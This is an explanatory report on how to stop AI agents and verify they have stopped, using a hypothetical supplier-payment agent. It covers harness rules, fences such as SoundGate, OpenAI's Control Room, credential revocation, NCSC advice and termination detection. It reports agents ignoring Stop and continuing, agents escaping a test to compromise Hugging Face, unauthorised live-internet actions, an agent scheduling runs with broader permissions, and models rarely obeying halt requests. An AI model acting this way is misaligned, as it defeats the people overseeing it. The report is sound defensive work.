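Cursor's explanation for commands already running can't account for this case, because the command had not started. The agent apparently treated Stop as a refusal of that one command and moved on to the next step. Joshi's rules for a stop prohibit this, and they also require the harness to tell the model later that nobody refused the command. An agent that is told only that a command was refused has good reason to look for another way to finish the task.

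## What can keep going after the agent has stopped?

Suppose a company has an agent that pays its suppliers. At 15:10 on a Friday, the finance manager notices that the bank details for one supplier, Hansen, look wrong. She suspects fraud and presses Stop. The harness follows Joshi's rule, so it makes no more tool calls and sends no more requests to the model. No tool call was running when she pressed Stop, so the main loop has ended.

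But the agent had been busy all afternoon, and six other things could still lead to a wrong payment.

| What is left | Who can stop it | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| A helper preparing payments to foreign suppliers | The harness, if it keeps track of its helpers | Yes, while the payments are still drafts |
| A background script copying new bank details into the accounts system | The harness, or someone with access to the computer | Yes, if the system keeps the old details |
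| A payment run scheduled for Monday at 09:00 | Whoever controls the scheduler, which may be the harness, the IT department or the bank | Yes, by cancelling it before Monday |
| A colleague's queued message, "Pay Lund's invoice too" | The harness, by clearing or holding its queue | Yes, until the agent acts on it |
| A request on a director's phone to approve a payment of €48,000 | The harness, by withdrawing it, or the director, by refusing | Yes, until the director taps "Allow" and the payment goes out |
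| A payment of €12,000 to Hansen that the bank has accepted | Only the bank | Perhaps, while it is pending |

The last row is the most urgent. An opinion article in Gulf News uses a similar example and points out that the business would have to find out whether the payment was pending, complete or still stoppable. Once the payment is complete, the business has to recover the money from the recipient, which will be difficult if the recipient is a fraudster.

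Perez compares stopping an agent to shutting down a chemical plant, where operators must follow a set order because an abrupt halt can cause an accident. A halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and someone has to close each one in turn.

### What the Stop button should reach

The harness can handle several of these leftovers itself. Joshi labels each rule for harnesses by the strength of its evidence. "Tested" means the rule passed a test in Joshi's own harness. "Believed" means the rule rests on reasoning, a single sighting, observation of other harnesses or incomplete tests. "Open" means the question is unresolved or the rule is known to fail in Joshi's harness.

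The rule that helpers stop along with the agent that started them is Tested. So is the rule that a stop withdraws every open approval request, so that the harness refuses a late "Allow". Without this second rule, a request could stay open on the director's phone all weekend. Joshi knew how five other harnesses handled unanswered requests, and four waited indefinitely. However, the harness can't withdraw a request that comes from the bank's own app.

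A harness may, however, leave background work running on purpose. Joshi's card on long-running tools warns that a stop must kill the current turn's processes but not earlier background work. If the agent started the bank-details script at 14:40, in a previous turn, the script would keep running after the stop at 15:10. That would suit someone who doesn't want to lose an hour-long backup, but a manager who suspects fraud would want the script stopped too.

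Joshi allows background work to continue after a stop if the harness notifies the model. But the model won't receive that notice until its next request, and the finance manager needs to know now whether anything is still running. She also can't rely on the status line, since one failure Joshi lists is a screen that shows "Nothing running" while a chat is waiting for approval.

Joshi's rules against losing queued messages are Tested, but a harness that reliably follows them also keeps "Pay Lund's invoice too" in the queue until after the stop.

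The scheduled run is harder to find. If the agent used the harness's own scheduler, the harness can list the job and cancel it. If the agent used a command to add the job to the operating system's scheduler, or scheduled a bank payment for Monday, the harness's only record may be a line in its log.

Joshi does limit such a job with a rule that a turn starting with nobody watching should immediately refuse any action that needs a person's approval. This rule is only Believed, and it doesn't cancel the job. If the company allows the agent to make payments under €5,000 without asking, the agent would still make those payments in Monday's run. Joshi also lists a case in which an agent schedules a second run with broader permissions than its own.

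### How stopped work can return

Even if the company deals with all six leftovers on Friday, the work can start again later. Joshi's cards on stopping, crash recovery and summaries contain most of the relevant rules.

| Rule | Tag | What could happen if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| After a stop, the harness tells the model only what is true | Open | The model reads that a payment was "aborted" when it went through, and pays again |
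| The log records an action with side effects before it starts | Tested | A payment leaves no trace, and a restarted agent repeats it |
| After a crash, every tool call has exactly one result, or the chat stays closed until a person resolves the uncertainty | Tested | The model guesses which payments went out |
| A call that never started is marked "not run" | Open | Unsent payments look the same as payments the bank may have received |
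| After a summary, the model still gets the person's typed messages word for word, up to a size limit | Tested | "Don't pay Hansen" disappears |
| After a summary, the model still gets the list of open tasks | Tested | The agent forgets which invoices are unpaid |

The marker an agent uses to resume after a crash can remain in place after a deliberate stop. Joshi tags this case "Believed". For example, if the IT department restarted the computer on Sunday to install updates, the agent would carry on with the next invoice.

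An agent that resumes after a stop may repeat a step it had already completed. On Monday the company corrects Hansen's details and tells the agent to resume. If the harness crashed during an earlier payment, the log shows that the payment started but not how it ended. Joshi's harness labels such a call "outcome unknown, check before repeating", which is good advice, but after a crash it also puts that label on calls that never started. If six payments were waiting and only the first went out, all six are marked "unknown". The model will leave five suppliers unpaid if it treats all six as sent, or pay the first supplier twice if it treats none as sent.

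The log can also lose records. Joshi's harness passes each record to the operating system before the action starts but doesn't force it onto the disk, so the record survives if someone kills the harness, but a power cut can erase it. The bank could then hold a payment that doesn't appear in the company's log. Resuming can also repeat a payment without any crash, because some frameworks, such as LangGraph, rerun an interrupted function from the beginning.

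*A saved plan* can remain after a stop, because many agents keep notes in ordinary files that the stop doesn't change. Suppose this agent's file lists 40 invoices, with 23 ticked off. On Tuesday another employee opens a new session and asks the agent to bring the supplier payments up to date. The model finds the list and starts on the remaining 17, including a second payment to Hansen. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the new run has its own authorisation, but the employee didn't know about the stop and the model had no information about it.

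A harness can mark tasks as cancelled in its own task list, but it may not detect that a particular text file is also a plan. Someone then has to write the stop into that file or move it out of the agent's reach. In another of Joshi's failure cases, even the harness's own list comes back empty after a summary and a restart, which would remove the "cancelled" marks along with the tasks.

A summary can leave out the stop, but a harness that follows Joshi's rules would usually preserve a typed "stop" because it keeps the person's messages word for word. If those messages exceed the size limit, the harness drops either the oldest or the largest first, and an old "stop" is at risk only if the oldest are dropped first.

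Joshi found that the harness stores a decision made by clicking an option as a tool result, not a typed message, so the summary omits it. This finding is tagged Believed. If the manager clicked "Exclude Hansen" in a dialog, the next summary could omit her decision. Pressing Stop doesn't produce a typed message either, and none of the three rules on Joshi's summary card is about stops, so a summary could keep the unpaid invoices but omit the decision to stop paying them.

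If the agent has reached its usage limit with the model provider, the harness may wait hours for the limit to reset and then send a message that starts a new turn. A stop has to cancel this wait too. Joshi lists such messages among those that can wrongly be treated as having the authority of a person who has since left.

### Stopping the agent from somewhere else

If the harness can't stop something the agent left running, someone may be able to stop it elsewhere. Perez argues this is possible because a model's output becomes an action only through conventional software. Whatever the model writes, somebody can revoke that software's credentials (its passwords and digital keys), close its account or cut its connection.

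Stopping everything is difficult because different parties control these points. The model's developer, the company that deploys the agent and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of the system, but none of them can stop all of it, according to Perez. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) makes the same point about powerful systems that run on many computers, which have "no single plug to pull". For the payment agent, control is divided roughly as follows.

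| Where someone intervenes | Who can do it | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness | The company | The main loop and the helpers it tracks | Earlier background work, outside schedules and accepted payments |
| The model service | The model's provider | All new replies, and so the main loop and the helpers | Scripts and scheduled jobs that don't use the model |
| Credentials | The company's IT department or the bank | New logins and new payment instructions | Accepted payments, and perhaps sessions that are already open |
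| The network | The IT department or the hosting company | Traffic between the agent's computer and other systems | Changes on the computer itself, and anything already at the bank |
| The bank | The bank | Pending payments and, if it blocks the agent, new ones | The agent and its work in every other system |

One row can involve more than one party. The company may be able to withdraw the agent's key, while only the bank can end a session the agent opened.

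Perez's account of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows the limits of stopping an agent at its target. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until it knew who operated the agents, Hugging Face could protect its own systems but couldn't ask the operator to stop them.

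A full stop may therefore need several parties to act together. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that fully specifies how to coordinate a stop or what to preserve during one. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at each site where someone can halt it, together with emergency powers over the infrastructure. Until something like that exists, the company has to make its own arrangements, including whom to call at the bank.

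### What the NCSC recommends

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems acted without permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that organisations should be able to halt an agent's activity immediately, including, when necessary, by restricting its network access and its communications with "model infrastructure", meaning the systems that run the model. The NCSC also warns against relying only on safeguards built into the model or the agent framework. Formal guidance is due to replace the advice.

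Cutting the link to the model stops the main loop and the helper from getting another reply, even if a faulty harness keeps sending requests. The bank-details script doesn't need the model, so it keeps running. Cutting the network stops the script from reaching an accounts system on another machine, and if the network is still cut on Monday, the scheduled run can't reach the bank. If the script and the accounts system are on the same computer, someone has to kill the script as well.

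Neither cut brings back the €12,000. Cutting the network may even make it harder to deal with, because the agent's software can no longer check the payment's status with the bank. The finance department needs its own way to contact the bank, such as a separate login or a telephone number.

An agent may still be able to reach its model after an organisation cuts its internet connection. DIGIT describes the NCSC's four-level scale for restricting an agent's network access, which runs from no restrictions to no external access and a model hosted on the organisation's own equipment. A model hosted this way would keep replying without the internet, so the organisation needs a separate way to disconnect it. Keeping the agent, its supporting systems and the model service apart where possible, as the NCSC advises, should make this easier.

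The NCSC also addresses the problem Hugging Face faced. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, organisations should make it as easy as possible for others to identify where an agent's activity comes from. A bank that can recognise the agent's payments knows whom to call and can hold those payments without freezing the company's wage payments.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

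To find out how often harmful AI systems are halted, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez set aside 80 to develop the coding rules. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then independently coded the other 1,400, and Perez resolved their disagreements using a procedure fixed in advance. Removing 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm left 1,213.

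In 972 of these, or about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 209 came from institutions, such as a regulator, a court, a hosting provider or a company withdrawing its product. The other 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system.

Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm, so withdrawing a system afterwards didn't qualify. The 80 percent therefore isn't the failure rate of stop buttons. In one incident, a security robot in a shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident counts as "no stop". By the same rule, shutting down the agent that afternoon wouldn't count as a stop if the payment to Hansen had been the only harm and had gone through before anyone noticed.

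The database also makes stops look rarer than they are. It contains only reported incidents, and people are less likely to report a harm that someone quietly prevented.

Perez then examined the 972 cases in which nobody stopped the system. In 340 of them, someone could have stopped it but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the technology or the legal or institutional authority to do it was missing. Authority was missing in 506 of those. That count depends partly on a coding rule that treated harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps.

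For agentic systems, the pattern was reversed. Technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Perez's definition of "agentic" includes machines, and the 30 cases involved 15 vehicles, eight robots, six software agents and one other system. A car that can't detect a hazard in time has little in common with a forgotten payment script, and six cases are too few to support a conclusion about whether engineers still have to build the means of stopping software agents. Perez also describes this breakdown as exploratory, because it wasn't among the hypotheses registered in advance.

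The coding is uncertain. Before Perez resolved the disagreements, the two models agreed in about 80 percent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. They can also make the same mistake. Perez chose 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, rechecked them, and changed five.

None of the three main coding questions covered what continued after a stop. The incident could have counted as a stop if the finance manager had halted the main loop in time to prevent most of the payments, even if the script had kept changing bank details until the evening.

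## What makes a stop binding whatever the model does?

A stop is binding if something other than the model blocks the next step. For the supplier-payment agent, the harness could block any further tool calls. A separate program could block each payment just before it goes to the bank. Or whoever controls the agent's access to the model and to its accounts could withdraw that access.

### Ending the loop

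Munirathinam built an interceptor, code around the agent's tool loop that scans every tool result for the Recuse halt line. When the interceptor finds that line, it ends the loop, so the model gets no further turn in which it could continue.

The test used the same six models and simulated task as the cooperative trials, in which the models stopped 23 percent of the time. With the interceptor, the loop ended in all 120 trials, and no tool ran after the halt, even when a model had requested several calls in one reply.

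Munirathinam describes the 120 stops as true by construction. The code ends the loop once the halt line arrives, whatever the model writes. Only a bug could have made a trial fail, such as running the rest of a batch before checking for the halt, so another harness would need its own test. The trials show that the code worked with six models' ways of calling tools, but they don't measure the models' willingness to stop.

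The interceptor also never ended a loop by mistake in 60 control trials, but those trials contained only harmless tool output. An agent that read a web page quoting the Recuse standard might well trigger it, since the standard's example contains a valid halt line. An attacker could also plant such a line. A model might ignore the line, but the interceptor would end the loop every time, so checking where halts come from matters more when the harness enforces them.

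The interceptor affects only the loop it wraps. A helper with its own unwrapped loop would keep running, and so would the background script that copies bank details. The interceptor also acts only when a tool returns a result, so it can't interrupt a command that is already running. Munirathinam doesn't present it as a defence against a hostile agent, which could avoid producing a result that contains the halt.

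### Checking each effect before it happens

When a tool runs on a worker thread, the thread can finish its work even after the loop ends. A fence prevents this work from having any effect by blocking every action from a stopped run at the point where it would take effect. *Stop Means Stop* describes a fence called SoundGate, which runs as a separate program. A tool must submit each consequential action to SoundGate and wait for the answer "release" before acting. Harmless lookups don't go through it.

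Each submission contains the identifier of the run, a key that names the particular effect (such as "pay invoice 311"), and a mark showing whether a person must approve it. SoundGate then makes these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If this run has already had a release for this key, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this effect, refuse.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
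5. Otherwise, release it.

*Hold until decided.* SoundGate holds every effect that needs approval until a person has decided, whatever the framework does with its branches. But it holds only the effects that the developer has marked as needing approval. In the earlier website release example, it would stop the premature message to the team only if the developer had marked that message too.

A rejected effect stays rejected if the agent submits it again. If the developer derives keys from an action's content, a reworded email counts as a new effect, and SoundGate holds it for a new decision.

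When LangGraph reruns an interrupted function, the function resubmits its earlier actions, and SoundGate refuses them under its *execute once* rule. The rule allows each action to run at most once, so if a tool crashes after the release but before it sends an email, SoundGate will refuse the retry and the email will never go out. The rule also depends on stable keys, because SoundGate can't recognise a repeat if the framework issues a new key each time it reruns a function.

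Under *fence on cancel*, cancelling a run discards everything the run has on hold and makes SoundGate refuse anything the run submits later, including work from a thread that could not be killed.

The fence covers only one run. If the employee who opens a new session on Tuesday asks for the same payments, the agent submits them under a new run identifier, and neither the cancellation nor the earlier releases affect them. Someone has to make sure that helpers share the original run's identifier or that a stop cancels their runs too.

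### Two payments at the moment of the stop

Suppose the payment agent uses SoundGate, and the finance manager presses Stop at 15:10 while two payments are on their way. A third, for €48,000, is waiting for the director.

| Time | What happens | SoundGate's response |
|---|---|---|
| 15:09:59.998 | A tool submits the payment to Lund | Release |
| 15:10:00.000 | The manager's stop arrives | Cancels the run and discards the €48,000 payment |
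| 15:10:00.001 | Another tool submits the payment to Hansen | Refused, run cancelled |
| 15:10:00.180 | The bank accepts the payment to Lund | None, because the release came earlier |
| 15:10:07.000 | The director taps "Allow" | Refused, run cancelled |

SoundGate handles one request at a time, so every submission comes either before or after the stop. Hansen's payment arrived a millisecond after the stop, so it will never go out under this run.

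Lund's payment went through 180 milliseconds after the stop. If the manager's screen already showed "stopped" by then, it was wrong. Khan acknowledges that SoundGate can't recall an effect it has released. SoundGate records the release but not whether the payment has gone through, so the harness should list Lund's payment as in flight until the bank confirms the outcome.

The length of this gap depends on where the developer puts the check. The mail tool described earlier spends ten seconds preparing an attachment before it sends the message. If it requests a release before preparing the attachment, a stop during those ten seconds comes too late. If it requests the release just before sending, the gap lasts only as long as the handover to the mail server. A function that deletes 1,000 contracts should likewise request a release before each deletion, because a single release at the start would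 cover all of them.

### The barrier trichotomy

Khan also argues that a framework needs some check of this kind. *Stop Means Stop* calls this argument the barrier trichotomy. It assumes that a framework can run several branches of a step at the same time, and that each branch's effects take place independently. It also assumes that an approval pause suspends only its own branch, and that no decision can arrive until the framework has returned control to the program that delivers it.

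Under these assumptions, when a step contains one action awaiting approval and another with an outside effect, the second can reach its commit point before anyone has made the approval decision. If nothing delays it, it takes effect during the pause, which is the leak Khan measured. If the framework's own scheduling delays it, actions with outside effects have to wait for the approval and can no longer run in parallel. The only other option is an admission check, in which a component outside that schedule holds the action at its commit point until it has a decision.

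The argument doesn't show that the check has to be a separate product. A framework could build one in, or accept the slower schedule, which would be fine for an agent that makes ten payments a day. Khan prefers an external program because a company can add one without waiting for each framework to fix its own scheduler, and because it keeps working when the framework changes.

The trichotomy concerns approval pauses, but similar reasoning applies to cancellation and time limits. If a framework can't interrupt a tool, it can wait for the tool to finish before reporting the stop, as CrewAI did when a time limit expired. It can also report the stop and let the tool take effect afterwards, or check for the stop just before the tool takes effect.

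### How well SoundGate has been tested

When every consequential action was routed through SoundGate, none of 1,200 runs with live models leaked, compared with 215 without it. As with the interceptor, the design almost guarantees this result, because the tool's own code waits for a release before acting. These runs tested approval pauses, not cancellation. Khan tested cancellation with scripted runs on all six frameworks. In each framework, work that survived the cancellation submitted its effect late and SoundGate refused it, with the same result in five repetitions.

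SoundGate adds little delay. In 20 simulated customer-service conversations from τ-bench, the agent submitted 20 changes, and SoundGate released all of them, taking a median of about 1 millisecond each and 3.3 at most. A conversation lasted more than half a minute. The sample was small and couldn't show whether the agent completed as many tasks as before, because its results already varied between runs.

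By default, SoundGate keeps its records in memory, so a restart would erase the list of cancelled runs. A durable mode writes each change to disk before answering, which raised the typical delay to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. The delay seems worthwhile for a stop that has to survive a crash. In Khan's test, the fence still held after he killed and restarted the program.

Khan also used formal verification, which means proving properties of a system mathematically or checking every state it can reach. Khan applied it to a model of the admission rules, mainly to check that no effect is released twice, no rejected effect is released, and nothing is released for a cancelled run. One tool checked about 75 million states without finding a violation, and another proved the central rules for any number of runs and keys. To compare the actual program with the model, Khan gave both the same 12 million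 random operations, and their answers never differed. This was a strong test, but it doesn't prove that the program matches the model.

The work found two mistakes, which Khan fixed. In an early version, resubmitting a held effect with its approval mark removed would release it, and a later approval would release it again. A late rejection could also leave an effect recorded as both released and rejected.

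### Every effect has to pass through the check

None of these proofs covers a tool that acts without checking with SoundGate. Security engineers call the missing condition complete mediation, meaning that every effect must pass through the check. Connecting a tool to SoundGate takes only 22 lines of Python, but the developer has to find every tool that needs it. If the developer forgets the refund tool, refunds will still go out after a stop.

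Khan offers a program that searches the code for unprotected calls, but it can't check third-party libraries. It is better to have the operating system block all network traffic from the tools except traffic to SoundGate. If the developer forgot to protect a refund tool, it then fails the first time anyone uses it, and the error alerts the developer. The blocked process can't reach the bank even after a release, so another process has to make the payment.

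Network rules don't stop a tool from deleting a file on the same computer. To prevent that, Khan tested further restrictions that block a tool from writing to files outside a permitted folder and from communicating with other local programs. They worked in the tests, though only on Linux.

The check also works on one outside action at a time. Some card payments take two requests, one to reserve the money and one to collect it. If a stop arrives between them, the fence blocks the collection, but the customer's money stays reserved until someone releases it.

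### Withdrawing access to the model

A stop can also cut off the model's replies rather than act on its tools. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post from November 2026, describes a central system that does this for the company's research jobs, such as training experiments and evaluations. The system halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) describes a system in which a job registers with Control Room. Control Room links the job to an approved safety case (a documented argument that the job is safe enough to run) and gives it an identifier, which the job includes in every request to a model. Before answering, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks whether the job still has permission. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, the engine refuses the request.

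According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because research code is scattered across teams and changes often, while requests can pass through the engines by only a few routes. Khan kept SoundGate outside the frameworks for much the same reason. Both systems also fail closed. If Control Room is unavailable, the engines deny every request, so a fault in it stops research instead of letting a stopped job continue.

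The job's own program can keep running after the stop, and so can any script it has already started. But Control Room prevents the model from reading the results and choosing what to do next, which matters most for an agent looking for ways around an obstacle.

The 35-second delay comes from caching. To handle the number of requests, the system reuses recent permissions for a while instead of looking them up for every request. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. In the meantime, a stopped job may receive several more replies, each of which can contain several tool calls.

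The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI as counting from the moment Control Room receives the instruction, so the figure also excludes the time it takes someone to notice the problem. Under a rule OpenAI described in August 2026, staff who receive an alert should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. When people make the decision, the 35 seconds may therefore be a small part of the total delay. A monitoring system that stops the job by itself would avoid most of that wait.

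These figures come from OpenAI. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results, how often it has used the system, or how many false alarms led to a stop. Control Room covers only research. OpenAI uses other means to take down the models it serves to customers, so the company with the payment agent couldn't use Control Room to stop the agent.

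### Revoking credentials

The payment agent needs a credential, such as a digital key, to instruct the bank. If the company revokes that credential, the bank should refuse the agent's next payment even if the model is still generating and the harness is faulty. Revoking it should also block Monday's payment run if the scheduled job logs in with the same credential and the bank hasn't already accepted its instructions.

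Whether the bank refuses depends on when it checks the token. In IT Brew's *Should IT pros worry about rogue AI agents?*, Raj Ananthanpillai, who heads an identity-verification company, advises blocking any action when the access token is missing, expired or revoked. Some services look up a token's status each time, but others accept a signed token until it expires, which causes a delay much like the one in Control Room. A five-minute token limits that delay to five minutes, while a month-long one makes revocation nearly useless.

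The agent also needs its own identity. If it uses the finance manager's login, revoking that login locks her out just when she needs to check what happened to Hansen's payment. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends giving each agent an identity separate from that of the person who launched it, with permissions specific to its task. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert advises companies to list all their agents, then manage them in small groups using the access controls their cloud provider already offers.

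### Whether an off switch is the right priority

Some security specialists think that limiting an agent's tools and credentials matters more than being able to switch it off. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) gives the example of a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public project. They didn't have to break out of the test environment, because it already let them do more than anyone had intended. Narrower access would have prevented these actions without anyone having to stop the agents.

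Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors agents, told IT Brew that a universal off switch is close to impossible to build and that companies should focus on the agents they control. In July 2026, two members of the US House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to halt those systems.

Tight permissions are useful because they work before anyone notices a problem, but an agent that pays suppliers needs permission to do so. Any limit strict enough to block a normal-sized payment to Hansen would have made the agent useless, so once the manager suspects fraud, she needs a stop. Permissions can still limit the damage. For example, capping payments at €20,000 a day reduces the loss if a stop comes an hour late.

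People also disagree about how abrupt a stop should be. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that even a convincing instruction to stop does little good if the agent can still use its tools. That favours enforcement, which works whether or not the model cooperates. But enforcement can interrupt the agent mid-task, which in the contracts move could leave 10,000 files locked. An agent that stops voluntarily can unlock them first, but it may not stop.

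According to ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, Check Point, which sells security software, argues that a kill switch should be the last resort. It makes an exception for an agent that an attacker has taken over, which should be stopped immediately and automatically. More often, Check Point believes, an agent is only pursuing its task too persistently, and a hard stop would leave useful work half done. The company also warns that people will find ways around safeguards that interrupt them too often.

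Check Point's alternative, steering, compares each planned action with the original task, blocks the dangerous ones and suggests a safe way forward. In the company's own research tests, steering prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents finished nearly as many tasks as they did without protection. Check Point has an interest in that result, and the tests weren't of a finished product. Steering also doesn't help a person who has changed their mind and wants the task to end.

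### A grace period before a forced stop

An operator can give an agent time to finish cleanly and still guarantee that it stops by asking first and enforcing the stop after a deadline. Operating systems can similarly ask a program to terminate, which gives it a chance to save its files, and kill it later if it is still running. Munirathinam recommends the same order for agents, with the cooperative halt as the first request and the interceptor as the reliable stop, but doesn't specify how long to wait between them.

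For the contracts move, a stop with a 60-second grace period could work like this:

| Time after the stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The harness starts no more batches and removes every tool except those for unlocking contracts and writing a report. It then tells the model to finish. |
| 0 to 60 seconds | The agent unlocks the 9,000 contracts that exist in only one place and reports which ones are duplicated. |
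| 60 seconds, or earlier if the agent has finished | The harness ends the loop and kills any remaining processes. The fence cancels the run, and the company revokes the agent's credentials. |

The harness has to remove the other tools before it sends the request. Otherwise, a model that ignored the request could use the 60 seconds to delete another batch of originals.

The fence, however, has to wait until the clean-up is finished. SoundGate refuses everything from a cancelled run, including clean-up commands, so cancelling at the start would block the command that unlocks the contracts. Alternatively, the company could give the clean-up its own run identifier and a credential that can only remove locks, which would let it cancel the main run immediately.

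Most of the models in Munirathinam's tests rarely stopped when asked, so they would probably have reached the deadline without doing anything useful. It is safer for the harness to run the clean-up as a fixed script and for the model to add only an explanation. The script may fail too, so the forced stop also has to be tolerable without any clean-up, for instance because the lock expires after an hour.

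If the operator suspects that an attacker controls the agent, the grace period should be zero. In other cases, a person may extend the deadline, but the agent shouldn't be able to.

The length of the grace period should allow for delays in enforcement. If the final step relied only on a system like Control Room, the model could keep receiving replies for up to 35 seconds after the deadline, so a 60-second grace period might last 95 seconds. Ending the loop in the harness at 60 seconds avoids that delay, and the slower cutoff is then needed only if the harness fails.

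## How can anyone check that an agent has ceased to act?

Half an hour after the finance manager pressed Stop, nothing new has appeared in the payment agent's window. The agent may have finished. It may be waiting for a usage limit to reset, after which it will carry on. It may be slow because the script that copies bank details has reached a large file. Or the window may have lost its connection to the harness, and payments could be going out that she can't see.

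If a step in a program may take any length of time, an observer who sees no activity can't tell whether the program has ended or is still working. A time limit helps. If no command may run for more than ten minutes, eleven minutes without activity rule out a slow command, provided that the observer would have seen it end. That may not be true after an emergency stop, because cutting the agent's network connection can also cut off the feed that the observer is watching.

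A confirmation can also mislead. The Eurasia Review opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* imagines an operator suspending a military logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service. The article argues that defence programmes should have to show, from independent records, that a stop has reached every delegated process.

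### Which records to check

The table ranks the evidence available to the finance manager from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's statement | That the model had read about the stop | Anything the harness didn't pass on |
| The harness's log | Which tool calls started and ended, as far as the harness knows | Work that the harness has lost track of |
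| The process list | Which programs are running on that computer now | Other computers, scheduled jobs and requests already sent |
| Credential use | Attempts to log in or give instructions after the stop, including refused ones | Work that uses another login, and programs that haven't tried yet |
| Records at the bank and in the accounts system | Which changes have taken effect and which are pending | Systems that nobody thought to check, and effects still to come |

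The first two come from the software she is trying to check. Joshi lists a case in which a harness handles an error internally and stores the turn as "completed", so the history shows no error. In another, the harness drops a reply, but a command from that reply keeps running under an identifier that the model never received. The model couldn't report that command, but the process list should show it.

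The bank's records are the best evidence about payments, because the agent doesn't write them. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, similarly advises treating an agent's account of its actions as a claim and relying on the logs of the system that received them. The advice is sound, though Parnes has an interest in it as the co-founder of a security company.

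Still, the bank's records only cover what has happened so far. They could show nothing wrong on Friday afternoon even with a payment run due on Monday. The process list is weaker evidence of whether money has moved but better evidence of what could happen in the next hour, since a script that is still running can still act. The credential log can reveal activity that appears nowhere else. If the bank refused a payment instruction at 15:32, no money moved, but something was still trying to pay a supplier 22 minutes after the stop.

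The ranking would change for a different agent. If an agent only edits files on one computer, there may be no credential log, so the process list and the files themselves matter most.

### When every part is idle and the work isn't over

Checking the components one by one can miss work that is on its way from one to another. Computer scientists call the general problem termination detection. They model a job as a set of processes that exchange messages. An active process can send messages, while an idle one does nothing until a message arrives, which may make it active again. The job has ended only if every process is idle and no message is in transit.

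Suppose the payment agent has a helper for foreign suppliers, and both can use a job queue, a program that accepts payment jobs and carries them out. Before the stop, they exchanged these messages:

1. The agent asked the helper to pay suppliers in Warsaw and Lisbon.
2. The helper sent the queue a job to pay Warsaw.
3. The queue confirmed to the helper that it had the job.
4. The helper told the agent that the Warsaw payment was under way.
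5. The helper sent the queue a job to pay Lisbon, which a network fault has delayed.

The Warsaw payment has since gone through. If someone could freeze everything and read the counters, they would find this:

| Participant | Messages sent | Messages received | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1 | 1 | Idle |
| Helper | 3 | 2 | Idle |
| Job queue | 1 | 1 | Idle |
| Total | 5 | 4 | |

All three participants are idle, but they have sent five messages and received four, so one is still in transit. When it arrives, the queue will pay the supplier in Lisbon. Someone who checked only the participants' states would wrongly conclude that the job is over.

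### How a count can come out even by accident

Nobody can freeze three programs on different computers at the same instant. A checker has to read their counters one after another, and the programs can send or receive messages between readings.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15:40:01 | The checker reads the queue: idle, 1 sent, 1 received |
| 15:40:02 | The Lisbon job reaches the queue, which sends the helper a confirmation and starts the payment |
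| 15:40:03 | The confirmation reaches the helper |
| 15:40:04 | The checker reads the helper: idle, 3 sent, 3 received |
| 15:40:05 | The checker reads the agent: idle, 1 sent, 1 received |

The totals are now five sent and five received, and every participant was idle when the checker looked, but the queue is busy paying Lisbon. The checker read the queue before the job arrived there and the confirmation was sent, but read the helper after it had received the confirmation. The totals match because they leave out one message received and one sent.

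Friedemann Mattern's 1987 paper *Algorithms for distributed termination detection* describes a fix called the four-counter method. It counts the messages sent and received, then counts both again after the first count has finished. The checker declares the job over only if every participant was idle when first visited and all four totals are equal.

In the example, suppose the queue has finished the Lisbon payment by the second count, which gives six sent and six received. The first count gave five and five, so the checker can't conclude anything yet and counts again. The third count also gives six and six. The second and third counts match, so the job was over by the end of the second count.

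The proof is short. Call the total received in the first count R1, the total sent in the second count S2, and any moment between the two counts T. Counters never go down, so R1 can't exceed the number of messages that the participants had really received by T, and S2 can't be lower than the number they had really sent by T. Nor can they have received more messages than they sent. Therefore:

```
R1  <=  really received by T  <=  really sent by T  <=  S2
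```

If R1 equals S2, all four numbers in that line must be equal. Since the middle two are equal, no message was in transit at T. Since the first two are equal, no participant received anything between the checker's first visit and T, so each one, having been idle at that visit, was still idle at T. The job had therefore ended by T.

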